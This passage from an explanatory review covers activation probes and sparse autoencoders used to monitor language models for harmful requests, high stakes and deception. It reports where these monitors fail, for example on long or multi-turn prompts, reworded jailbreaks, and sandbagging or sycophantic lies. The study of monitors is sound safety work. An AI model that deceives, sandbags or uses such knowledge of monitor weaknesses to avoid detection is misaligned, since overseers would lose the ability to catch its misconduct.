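Here x̂ₘ is the activation rebuilt from only the first m features. For Gemma-2-2B, m had five values, from 2,048 to 65,536. In the S example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for the S feature but not the "short" feature. If the S feature were inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary would have nothing to represent that word, so its error would rise. The general S feature therefore stays active, and a larger dictionary can add the specific "short" feature.

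The method greatly reduced absorption on the first-letter task. The table compares it with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number for each token. Both SAEs had an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

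Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. The small loss is expected, because absorption is an efficient way to rebuild activations with few features. Training also took about 50% longer.

Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing on 35 classification tasks. They also did better in a test similar to SHIFT, which removes the features for a known cue. This second result is encouraging for cases where the cue can be identified in advance.

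Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption tenfold, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing when they compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka. If absorption were the main reason that SAE probes do worse than linear probes, this reduction should have had a clearer effect. Absorption may still matter more on unfamiliar texts, where features can more often fail to activate when their concept is present.

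Matryoshka training also worsens hedging, in which an SAE with too few features mixes concepts that tend to occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Feature Hedging* by training an SAE with a single feature on data containing two concepts, where the second occurred only with the first. The feature mostly represented the first concept but also included the second, about a quarter as strongly. This mixture lowers the average reconstruction error, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent it. The innermost dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE is especially prone to hedging because it is small.

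Hedging can make an SAE's feature for one concept include some of a second, correlated concept. The amount can be negative when the second concept is less common in the presence of the first. Suppose slang rarely appears near medical terms in an SAE's training text, and the SAE has a feature for medical terms but none for slang. Slang would then lower the medical feature's value, so the feature would be too weak on messages from patients who describe their symptoms informally. Balancing the labelled examples would not correct the feature, because the correlation comes from the SAE's unlabelled text.

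Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging fell sharply as the number of features grew but never reached zero. They suspect it is one of the core reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods, although they did not test how much of the gap it explains.

### Information lost in reconstruction

The defects so far concern how an SAE divides information among its features. An SAE can also lose the information altogether. The linear probes that Smith and colleagues trained on rebuilt activations show how much this can matter. Such a probe has as many weights as an ordinary linear probe and indirectly uses all the active features, so a poor choice of a few features cannot explain its losses. The table shows how much lower its AUROC was than that of a probe on the original activations:

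| SAE | Loss on new texts from the training source | Loss on unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar texts, the probe on the original activations put only about one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one in twenty for the probe on activations rebuilt by the original SAE. This loss in accuracy was about 27 times as large as on familiar texts. Training the SAE further on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and even that improvement is uncertain because Smith and colleagues warn that their set-up may be noisy.

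A small average error can hide a serious loss if the missing information is redundant in the training data. Suppose harmful intent appears in two directions, A and B. Direction A reflects the typical wording of a jailbreak, and B reflects the request itself. In the labelled training data, harmful prompts have a value of 3 on both and harmless prompts have 0 on both. The new source uses different jailbreaks, so A is 0 for all its prompts. The SAE keeps A and discards B:

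| Activations | Scores in training, harmful and harmless | Scores on the new source, harmful and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original, score = A + B | 6 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Rebuilt without B, score = A | 3 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Both probes separate the training classes perfectly. On the new source, the first probe's AUROC stays at 1, while the second's falls to 0.5. Yet omitting direction B would barely increase the SAE's training loss. If B is active on one token in 10,000 of general text, discarding it adds only 9/10,000 to the mean squared error.

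The DeepMind results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The SAE may also reconstruct unusual prompts less accurately in general, because its training text contained few like them. In either case, low reconstruction error on ordinary text is weak evidence that an SAE keeps the information a detector needs on other kinds of text.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual measure of reconstruction can be misleading even on ordinary text. Language models produce extremely large values at a few tokens, often the first one, and in a few of an activation's dimensions. In some models, these massive activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reproduces everything else badly.

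If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1/(1 − w) is about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance in its activations, but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The dominant direction contains little information about a text's meaning. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four tasks: film review sentiment, product review sentiment, news topics and emotions. Removing the direction from the raw activations changed the probes' average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. Probes that used only this direction were about 40% accurate at best, compared with roughly 35% for guessing.

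To correct the problem, the researchers subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the rebuilt activation afterwards. This lets the SAE use its limited number of active features for the rest of the activation. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% for Qwen and by 1% to 5% for the other models. Classification barely changed. These are average accuracies over the four tasks for probes with 20 SAE features, next to a linear probe on raw activations:

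| Model | Standard SAE | Corrected SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.9% | 79.3% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 79.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.8% | 80.1% | 86.4% |

The correction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in all eight models tested, although changes on individual tasks ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points. Even for Qwen, where the correction removed a third of the hidden error, the SAE probe remained about seven points behind. Using 100 features instead of 20 raised the probe's accuracy more than the correction did, to 82.0% with the standard SAE.

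All of these test texts came from the same sources as the training texts. The DeepMind result shows that information can seem unimportant in such a test and still matter after a shift, so the correction might help more on unfamiliar inputs. But massive activations are unlikely to explain why SAE probes failed in the three studies from 2025, which used Gemma Scope SAEs. For those SAEs, the unexplained share of variance is only a few per cent higher outside the dominant direction than overall. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice as high outside that direction as overall, yet Fomin's clearest win for an SAE probe used an SAE from that set.

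## What do trained probes learn, and when does it fail to transfer?

A linear probe on raw activations keeps information that an SAE loses, but it learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be the concept. In the DeepMind team's first data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could lower its training loss by treating questions as a sign of harmlessness.

### Finding a cue in the training data

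Smith and colleagues noticed this fault through the SAE feature for question marks. They are not sure they would have noticed it with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand. The SAE can come from a different model than the one the probe will monitor, because the fault is in the texts. A developer could check a dataset with Gemma 2 and its public SAEs, then train the probe on a larger model that has no SAE.

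Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.82 by itself, yet it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. They then found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human texts in a space. Their probes used only the last token's activation, which probably made this cue especially easy to learn.

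A linear probe can expose the same fault without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression, trained on this dataset, over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation. In the training set, a final full stop tends to go with AI writing. The Pile was not assembled around the labels, and full stops appear in every kind of text in it, so high scores on them show that the probe uses them as a cue.

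A linear probe gives each token a single score, so the highest-scoring tokens in this check may show only the strongest pattern the probe uses. SAE features can show several patterns separately, and Neuronpedia already has descriptions of many features. With either method, a person still has to recognise a pattern as a cue, which is easier for a question mark than for a difference in topic.

### Harmful wording without harmful intent

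Probes for harmful requests can depend on how a request is phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each classifier on last-token activations from one harmful dataset and Alpaca's harmless instructions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but they detected between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which was not used for training, depending on the model and the training set.

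This looks very different from the AUROC of 0.999 in the DeepMind test, but Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply even when a classifier still ranks examples well. Their classifiers correctly labelled 79% to 95% of an unfamiliar harmless set, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of the drop.

A controlled test gives better evidence that the classifiers rely on a cue other than harmful content. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original requests labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning, the classifiers correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The classifiers also mislabelled as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions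 that contain alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

The classifiers didn't need to learn more than this to fit their training data. A naive Bayes model, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on prompts from the training sources. The classifiers did need to learn more from the DeepMind team's cleaned data, because some of the harmless prompts contained alarming text. This may be a large part of why the team's linear probe transferred so well.

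### High-stakes conversations

Synthetic training data can be enough for a probe to transfer. McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on data from GPT-4o, which first described a wide range of situations, then wrote queries for each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91 on six outside datasets, five of them made up of natural text.

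GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets, and the researchers dropped cases it found ambiguous. The score therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o on fairly clear cases, although the researchers labelled a sample themselves and their labels were highly consistent with GPT-4o's.

The probe still relied on some cues after the researchers removed queries with telltale words. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious. So did humour, ethical-sounding language such as "responsible money laundering", and a harmless task placed before a harmful one. A high average over six datasets can hide many such errors, because each cue affects only a small share of the texts.

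### Deception probes on new datasets

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe to detect an intention to deceive, using the same kind of matched honest and deceptive instructions as Bajwa and Poesio. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on responses in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging), and that it outperformed Apollo's SAE probes. But it sometimes flagged honest responses, and a follow-up study found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. They may partly detect a departure from plain factual writing.

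In August 2026, an independent test ran the responses Apollo had released through five smaller models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but only 0.468 on the other two.

Probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, where chance is 0.5. At 0.157, a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one only 15.7% of the time, so a monitor that flags high scores would mostly flag honest responses. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.843, but you would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the reversal was necessary.

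A reversed score therefore shows that the probe's direction carries information about the new labels. Without the five reversed results, the mean across datasets would still be only about 0.52, so poor transfer was not limited to that pair.

The test does not contradict Apollo's result. The test's probes learned from whole deception datasets instead of matched instructions, and the small models were reading answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written. Their activations might show that a text looks deceptive without containing any intention to deceive. The format also changed, from free conversation in the role-playing data to multiple-choice answers in the sandbagging data. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 on sandbagging when trained on that dataset, which suggests an easy cue was available.

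The choice of layer may also matter. In the August test, which used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.157 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained role-playing probes on the same model at layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had found best for transfer. Their probe scored 0.606, which is still poor but no longer reversed.

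To test whether the activations lacked the information needed to detect sandbagging, they also reduced the activations to the top 100 principal components of the role-playing examples, the directions along which those examples varied most. A probe trained on sandbagging labels within those 100 directions reached 0.869, so the information was present, but the probe trained on role-playing labels had learned a direction that did not transfer.

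Yoo and Skapars then kept the training labels and changed only which components the probe could use:

| Components available to the role-playing probe | AUROC on an insider-trading report | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| A small set chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

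The last row is an upper bound, because the selection used labels that a real user would not have. For the middle row, a language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described what the component seemed to represent, and rated how well it should generalise. Using these ratings improved transfer without any labels from the new datasets. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily did not transfer better than the full activations. Removing cues by their meaning can therefore help a linear probe too, though the gain on sandbagging was small and the experiment covered one model and one training dataset.

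### One kind of deception or several?

Natarajan and colleagues tested Apollo's instruction pair on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt instructs the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on questions where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned.

They then wrote 57 other pairs of instructions, 23 of them based on a psychological classification that includes bluffs, concealment and white lies, along with some controls. Using the best of these 23 pairs for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. On the questions with pressure to lie, a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers picked the best pairs by their test results, and the best of 23 will score well partly by luck. The one probe they chose in advance, using a few examples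 from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721.

Probes trained directly on each deception dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that success may come from cues specific to the dataset, but the size of the gap makes it unlikely that the model's activations lacked the information.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) found a similar pattern on Llama-3.3-70B, the model Apollo used. Probes were trained on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But all of the probes did poorly (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with the user.

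One of their datasets shows how a score can fall below 0.5. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest and labeled true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. It had presumably learned in part to give true statements a higher output, which was correct in its training data but wrong elsewhere.

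A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so one direction can cover these different kinds of lying. Training on only one kind often fails to find that direction. The result doesn't show transfer, because every kind of lie in the test also appeared in training. Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception could still escape a broadly trained probe.

They also found a measure that predicts how well a probe will transfer. For a probe with weights u, trained on one dataset, and a probe with weights v, trained on the test dataset, it is

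similarity = u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each direction. The ordinary cosine leaves out Σ and treats all directions alike. Suppose u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), which are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the activations have a variance of 100 in the first number and 1 in the second, and the two vary independently, the similarity is 99/101, or 0.98. The second number hardly varies, so the probes rank examples almost identically.

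This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of a working probe will usually work too, so the close fit is not very surprising. The measure can help users explain a failure afterwards but not predict one, because finding v requires labels from the new dataset.

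The test data may also explain part of the disagreement over deception probes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If a model lies because a prompt told it to play a liar, a detector of strategic deception arguably should not flag the lie, but several of these datasets label such lies as deceptive, so not flagging them counts as a miss.

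### Longer prompts to Gemini

For the Gemini probes, the hardest change was in the length of the prompt rather than the concept. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly in prompts of under 10,000 tokens. They then hid similar requests in prompts full of computer code, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens for the harmless versions. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed and the share of ordinary long prompts it flagged wrongly:

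| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Attention within windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
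| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

In these results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed most of the attacks, whereas Kramár and colleagues describe its weakness as false alarms on such prompts. Dilution can explain the missed attacks. Suppose one harmful token's q·x value is 5 higher than that of every other token, which makes its weight about 148 times as large as each of theirs. It gets 60% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt but less than 0.02% in a 900,000-token prompt, where the harmless tokens determine the score.

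Averaging within windows of ten tokens prevents this dilution, because the same token gets 94% of its window's weight regardless of prompt length. Taking the maximum over single tokens also prevents it, but produced about six times as many false alarms as the windowed probe.

Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing the pooling but cost 22 times as much, because the activations of long prompts do not fit in the memory of the training chips. Trying 100 random starting points for each type of probe and choosing the best by validation typically lowered the error by 0.003. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it by about 0.039.

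Even with better pooling, the windowed probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages, even though the training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer needs both a suitable design and varied training data. They also recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about 8% of prompts, the combined error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone.

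### A harmful request is not a harmful reply

A probe can transfer perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The DeepMind team and Kramár and colleagues labelled the user's request, not the model's response. These labels suit a filter on incoming prompts, but they do not show whether the model will behave safely.

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refuses. A probe trained to detect harmful requests correctly gives the prompt a high score, 0.998, while one trained to predict unsafe responses correctly gives it a low score, 0.069.

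An input probe can look like a fair predictor of behaviour even if it cannot tell compliance from refusal, because harmful requests lead to more unsafe responses. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the model complies with 50 of those 500. A perfect input probe scores the 50 unsafe cases above all 500 harmless prompts, but does no better than chance at separating them from the 450 harmful requests that the model refuses. Its AUROC for unsafe behaviour is therefore (500 + 0.5 × 450)/950, or 0.76.

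In the researchers' first set of tests, probes for harmful requests averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on the requests and 0.83 on the model's behaviour. Language models that judged safety from the responses scored 0.84 on behaviour, so the lower score was not specific to probes. The tests were also flawed because the same requests could appear in both training and test data, and numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels.

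Li and colleagues corrected both faults in a later experiment, training new probes to predict whether the response would be unsafe from activations at the last token of the prompt. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so the probe was not just detecting harmful requests. On three other models, the overall AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938.

A probe can therefore predict behaviour from activations if its training labels describe behaviour. But the labels came from other language models, which may share errors, and the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Li and colleagues tested input probes on an outside dataset, where the probes scored 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier that used only word frequencies. They report no such test for the behaviour probes.

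### What separates probes that transfer

Training on varied data has the most direct support as a way to improve transfer. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes on Gemma 3 models scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the writing style changed. After training on several styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles not in the training data. This held at both 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the original failure came from narrow training data, not from model size or the limits of a linear classifier.

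More varied training data does not always help. Li and colleagues found that input probes did little better than chance on prompts that mix two languages, and training on ten languages left average performance almost unchanged. New examples help when they break the correlation between a cue and the label. Examples in ten separate languages may not do that for prompts that switch languages mid-sentence.

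Matched pairs are designed to break such links, but the probe can still learn any difference that remains between the two members of a pair. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie detector on 12 facts from one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. The AUROC was 1.0 in every combination. But the lies all shared a template, so the probe may have learned the template rather than anything about deception, as the paper acknowledges. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of instruction pair, the contrasting wording placed before the facts, accounted for 71% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%.

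It is less clear that a probe needs a single, simple target concept to transfer well. Deception takes many forms, and probes for it often transfer badly, which fits that idea. But "high-stakes" covers medical advice, threats and financial decisions, and probes for it transferred well after training on a wide range of situations. The studies also differ in their models, layers and data, so they cannot show how much the concept itself matters.

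Transfer can also depend on the task the model is performing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) applied probes trained on arithmetic statements to factual ones. One probe transferred weakly when the model only read the statements, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to judge whether they were true. On harder tasks this instruction did not help, because the activations for true and false statements overlapped too much. Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes may similarly benefit from the instructions in their prompts.

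When the new domain is known, training on a few labelled examples from it may be the simplest remedy. McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes by training them further on 32 examples from the target dataset. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best language model they had prompted for the same task. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained first on synthetic conversations did better than probes trained only on the real ones.

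## If concepts are stored as directions, can a linear classifier always read them?

A linear probe that fails on new texts may only need more varied training data. But more data can help only if a single linear rule is able to detect the concept in both the old texts and the new ones. Researchers often take this for granted because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept:

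y = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here y is the activation and zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the text. Each column aᵢ of the matrix A is the direction for concept i. A question about cooking, for example, might have an activation made up of a "question" direction, a "cooking" direction and a few others.

A model that can write about almost any subject probably needs far more concepts than an activation has dimensions. Storing more concepts than dimensions is called superposition, and it makes the concepts' directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if each text contains only a few concepts, because few directions are then in use at once.

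Some early support for this picture came from small models. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) estimated how many directions are needed to reconstruct an activation. Token embeddings needed far fewer directions than random data, and activations in four small BERT models looked sparse at every layer. But the estimate was reliable only up to about 20 active directions. Data with many more concepts than dimensions also starts to look random, so the method could miss strong superposition.

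### Storing a concept and reading it

The hypothesis describes how a model stores concepts, and a probe also has to read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as separate claims. Linear representation means that activations have the form y = Az. Linear accessibility means that for each concept there is a set of probe weights b whose score, b·y, stays close to the concept's strength on every text. For concept i, the score is

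b·y = zᵢ(b·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(b·aⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other concepts. The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from whatever else the text contains. The probe works if b·aᵢ is 1 and the interference stays near zero.

The best probe direction can therefore differ from the concept's own direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A probe with the weights (1, 0) responds equally to both. With the weights (1, −1), it gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" perfectly even though the two concepts overlap. If there were a third concept, usually no probe could respond to "cat" alone, because in two dimensions a probe can be at right angles to two directions only if they lie on the same line.

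We have good reason to expect models to keep most of their concepts readable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) argues that a neuron in the next layer computes a linear function of the activation, so it can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step. A model that uses a concept should therefore learn to store it where later layers can read it without much interference. But training encourages this only on the texts it includes, so it does much less to prevent interference between concepts that rarely appear together in those texts.

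### Three concepts in two dimensions

The smallest case of superposition already shows how a perfect probe can fail. Suppose a model stores harmful intent (z₁) as the direction (1, 0), chemistry (z₂) as (0, 1) and politeness (z₃) as (−1, −1). Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and a text contains at most two of them. The probe has to flag texts in which harmful intent is above 0.5. Its training data includes two of the three possible pairs:

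| Concepts in the text | Activation | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent and chemistry | (z₁, z₂) | Yes |
| Chemistry and politeness | (−z₃, z₂ − z₃) | Yes |
| Harmful intent and politeness | (z₁ − z₃, −z₃) | No |

The rule "flag the text if the first number is above 0.5" makes no mistakes on the training data. That number is the strength of harmful intent for the first pair, and it is never above 0 for the second, where harmful intent is absent.

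On polite harmful requests, politeness subtracts from the first number. If both strengths are uniformly random, half of these texts have harmful intent above 0.5, but the first number is above 0.5 in only an eighth of all the texts. The rule therefore finds 25% of the positives and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 62.5%.

The score still ranks these texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85, so part of the problem is the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0 would raise accuracy on this pair to 75%.

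Training on all three pairs would help more, but no linear rule can classify all of them correctly. A text with harmful intent of 0.6 and chemistry of 1 has the activation (0.6, 1), and a text with harmful intent of 0.6 and politeness of 1 has the activation (−0.4, −1). Halfway between them is (0.1, 0), the activation of a text with harmful intent of only 0.1. A linear score at the midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so a rule that flags both harmful texts must also flag the harmless one. As a compromise, flagging texts where the activation's first number minus half its second is above 0.25 gives an accuracy of 87.5% on each pair that includes harmful intent.

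A decoder given the three directions can do better by finding a sparse combination of concepts that produces each activation. For example, a request with harmful intent of 0.9 and politeness of 0.6 has activation (0.3, −0.6), which the linear rule misses because 0.3 is below 0.5. Many combinations produce this activation, since adding the same amount to all three concepts changes nothing. Harmful intent of 1.0, politeness of 0.7 and 0.1 of the third concept would fit equally well. But the original strengths are the only combination with at most two concepts and no negative values, so the decoder recovers them exactly.

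For these directions, sparse decoding gives a simple formula for harmful intent:

z₁ = max(0, y₁ + max(0, −y₂))

The inner term adds back the amount that politeness subtracted. A small neural network could learn this formula from labelled examples of all three pairs, but examples of only the first two would not favor it over the linear rule.

### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

In larger models, whether a linear probe can work depends on the number of dimensions d, the number of concepts m, and the largest number of concepts that can be present in one text, k. (This k has nothing to do with the number of features in a k-sparse probe.) Garg and colleagues compare the dimensions needed to read every concept in every allowed combination, leaving out constant factors:

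| Way of reading | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
| One linear probe for each concept | At least (k²/log k) · log(m/k), and k² log m is enough |

If the number of concepts in a text doubles, a nonlinear method needs up to about twice as many dimensions, while linear probes need nearly four times as many. The first result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and Garg and colleagues proved the second.

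The number of dimensions needed grows with k² because interference from the other concepts adds up. If every concept has a strength of at most 1 and any two directions overlap by at most μ, the other concepts can change a probe's score by up to kμ. To keep this error below ε, the overlap must be at most ε/k. Random directions for m concepts overlap by less than μ if there are about log m/μ² dimensions, and substituting μ = ε/k gives k² log m/ε².

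The number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts, so linear probes can in principle read far more concepts than there are dimensions. Superposition alone therefore doesn't prevent linear probes from reading concepts, but having many concepts in the same text makes them difficult to read.

The lower limit also applies to yes-or-no classification, even with a bias and an activation function. A single ReLU or JumpReLU feature in an SAE is a linear score followed by such a function, so it has the same limit as a linear probe. A classifier that combines several features can go beyond this limit, as the formula for harmful intent does.

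Using these formulas, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a million concepts with 100 present at once require about 920 dimensions for nonlinear reading and 20,000 for linear reading. A model with 4,096 dimensions would have enough for nonlinear reading but far too few for linear reading. However, these figures ignore the formulas' unknown constants. At these sizes, the theorem behind the larger figure also covers only errors above about 2.2, which is more than the strength of any concept. The figures show how quickly the requirements grow, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular model has enough dimensions.

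The limits also describe the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other concepts at full strength all pushed a probe's score the same way, they would change it by about 1.6. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical change is 10/64, or about 0.16. This is small compared with a concept of strength 1, which may partly explain why linear probes work so well on ordinary texts. A probe can still fail on a new source of text if that text often combines concepts whose interference adds up.

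### Solving for the concepts in each text

An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a code in a single pass, with weights that stay fixed after training. Sparse coding, an older method, solves a separate problem for each activation. Given a dictionary W, it looks for the code h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The two terms are the same as in an SAE's training loss with an L1 penalty. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with every value in the code at zero. It then repeatedly changes the code to reduce the error, shrinks all the values and sets the smallest to zero, until the code nearly stops changing. This takes more computation than one pass through an encoder, but the result depends only on the activation and the dictionary. An encoder can learn which concepts usually occur together in its training data, and that may mislead it when they occur in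 new combinations.

In a toy test with three concepts in two dimensions, even an SAE trained with full supervision failed on the pair left out of training, while sparse coding recovered all the concepts. The accuracy of about 0.97 with a known dictionary, described earlier, came from the same kind of test with 50 to 10,000 concepts.

Nobody has the true dictionary for a language model, so the researchers also learned a dictionary from the activations. They alternated between solving for the codes and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the remaining error. With up to 500 concepts, the learned dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it was less accurate than the linear probe. At 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect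 match.

More data helped this method but not SAEs. In a test with 100 concepts, 10 of them present at once, and 47 dimensions, the correlation between the recovered and true concept strengths rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. Classifiers trained on SAE codes did worse than linear probes however much data the SAEs had.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues changed their explanation for the SAEs' failure. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings in August 2026, they blamed the encoder and said that solving for each code separately helps substantially, even with an SAE's dictionary. In a later version of the paper, they blamed the dictionary instead. They kept each SAE's dictionary, replaced its encoder with FISTA, and found no meaningful improvement. Many of the dictionary's directions were wrong, and a better way of solving for the code cannot correct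 them.

If the later version is right, anyone who already has an SAE needs a better dictionary. Keeping the current one and using more computation on each text would be enough only if the encoder were at fault. In these tests, neither SAE training nor the older method could learn a better dictionary for thousands of concepts.

On real language models, the gains from sparse coding were small. The researchers trained classifiers for eight text classification tasks, using the small model Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. These are the average accuracies:

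| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| TopK SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and beat raw activations on six, but its average lead over raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points. That is a small gain for a method that requires learning a dictionary of 16,384 directions and solving a separate optimization problem for every input.

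These tests used new texts from the same sources as the training data, so they could not reveal the failure the synthetic tests were designed to find. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-text benchmark that leaves out known combinations of concepts.

It is unclear how often linear probes fail for this reason in practice. The synthetic activations came from a fixed mixture of concepts, whereas a language model can learn directions that keep its most useful concepts separate. Linear probes have also generally done better than SAE probes on unfamiliar natural text, although this does not rule out a better nonlinear method. The theory shows that a linear probe can fail even when the model stores every concept linearly, but not that this caused the failures on deception or harmful requests, many of which have simpler explanations in the training data.

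### What a successful probe proves

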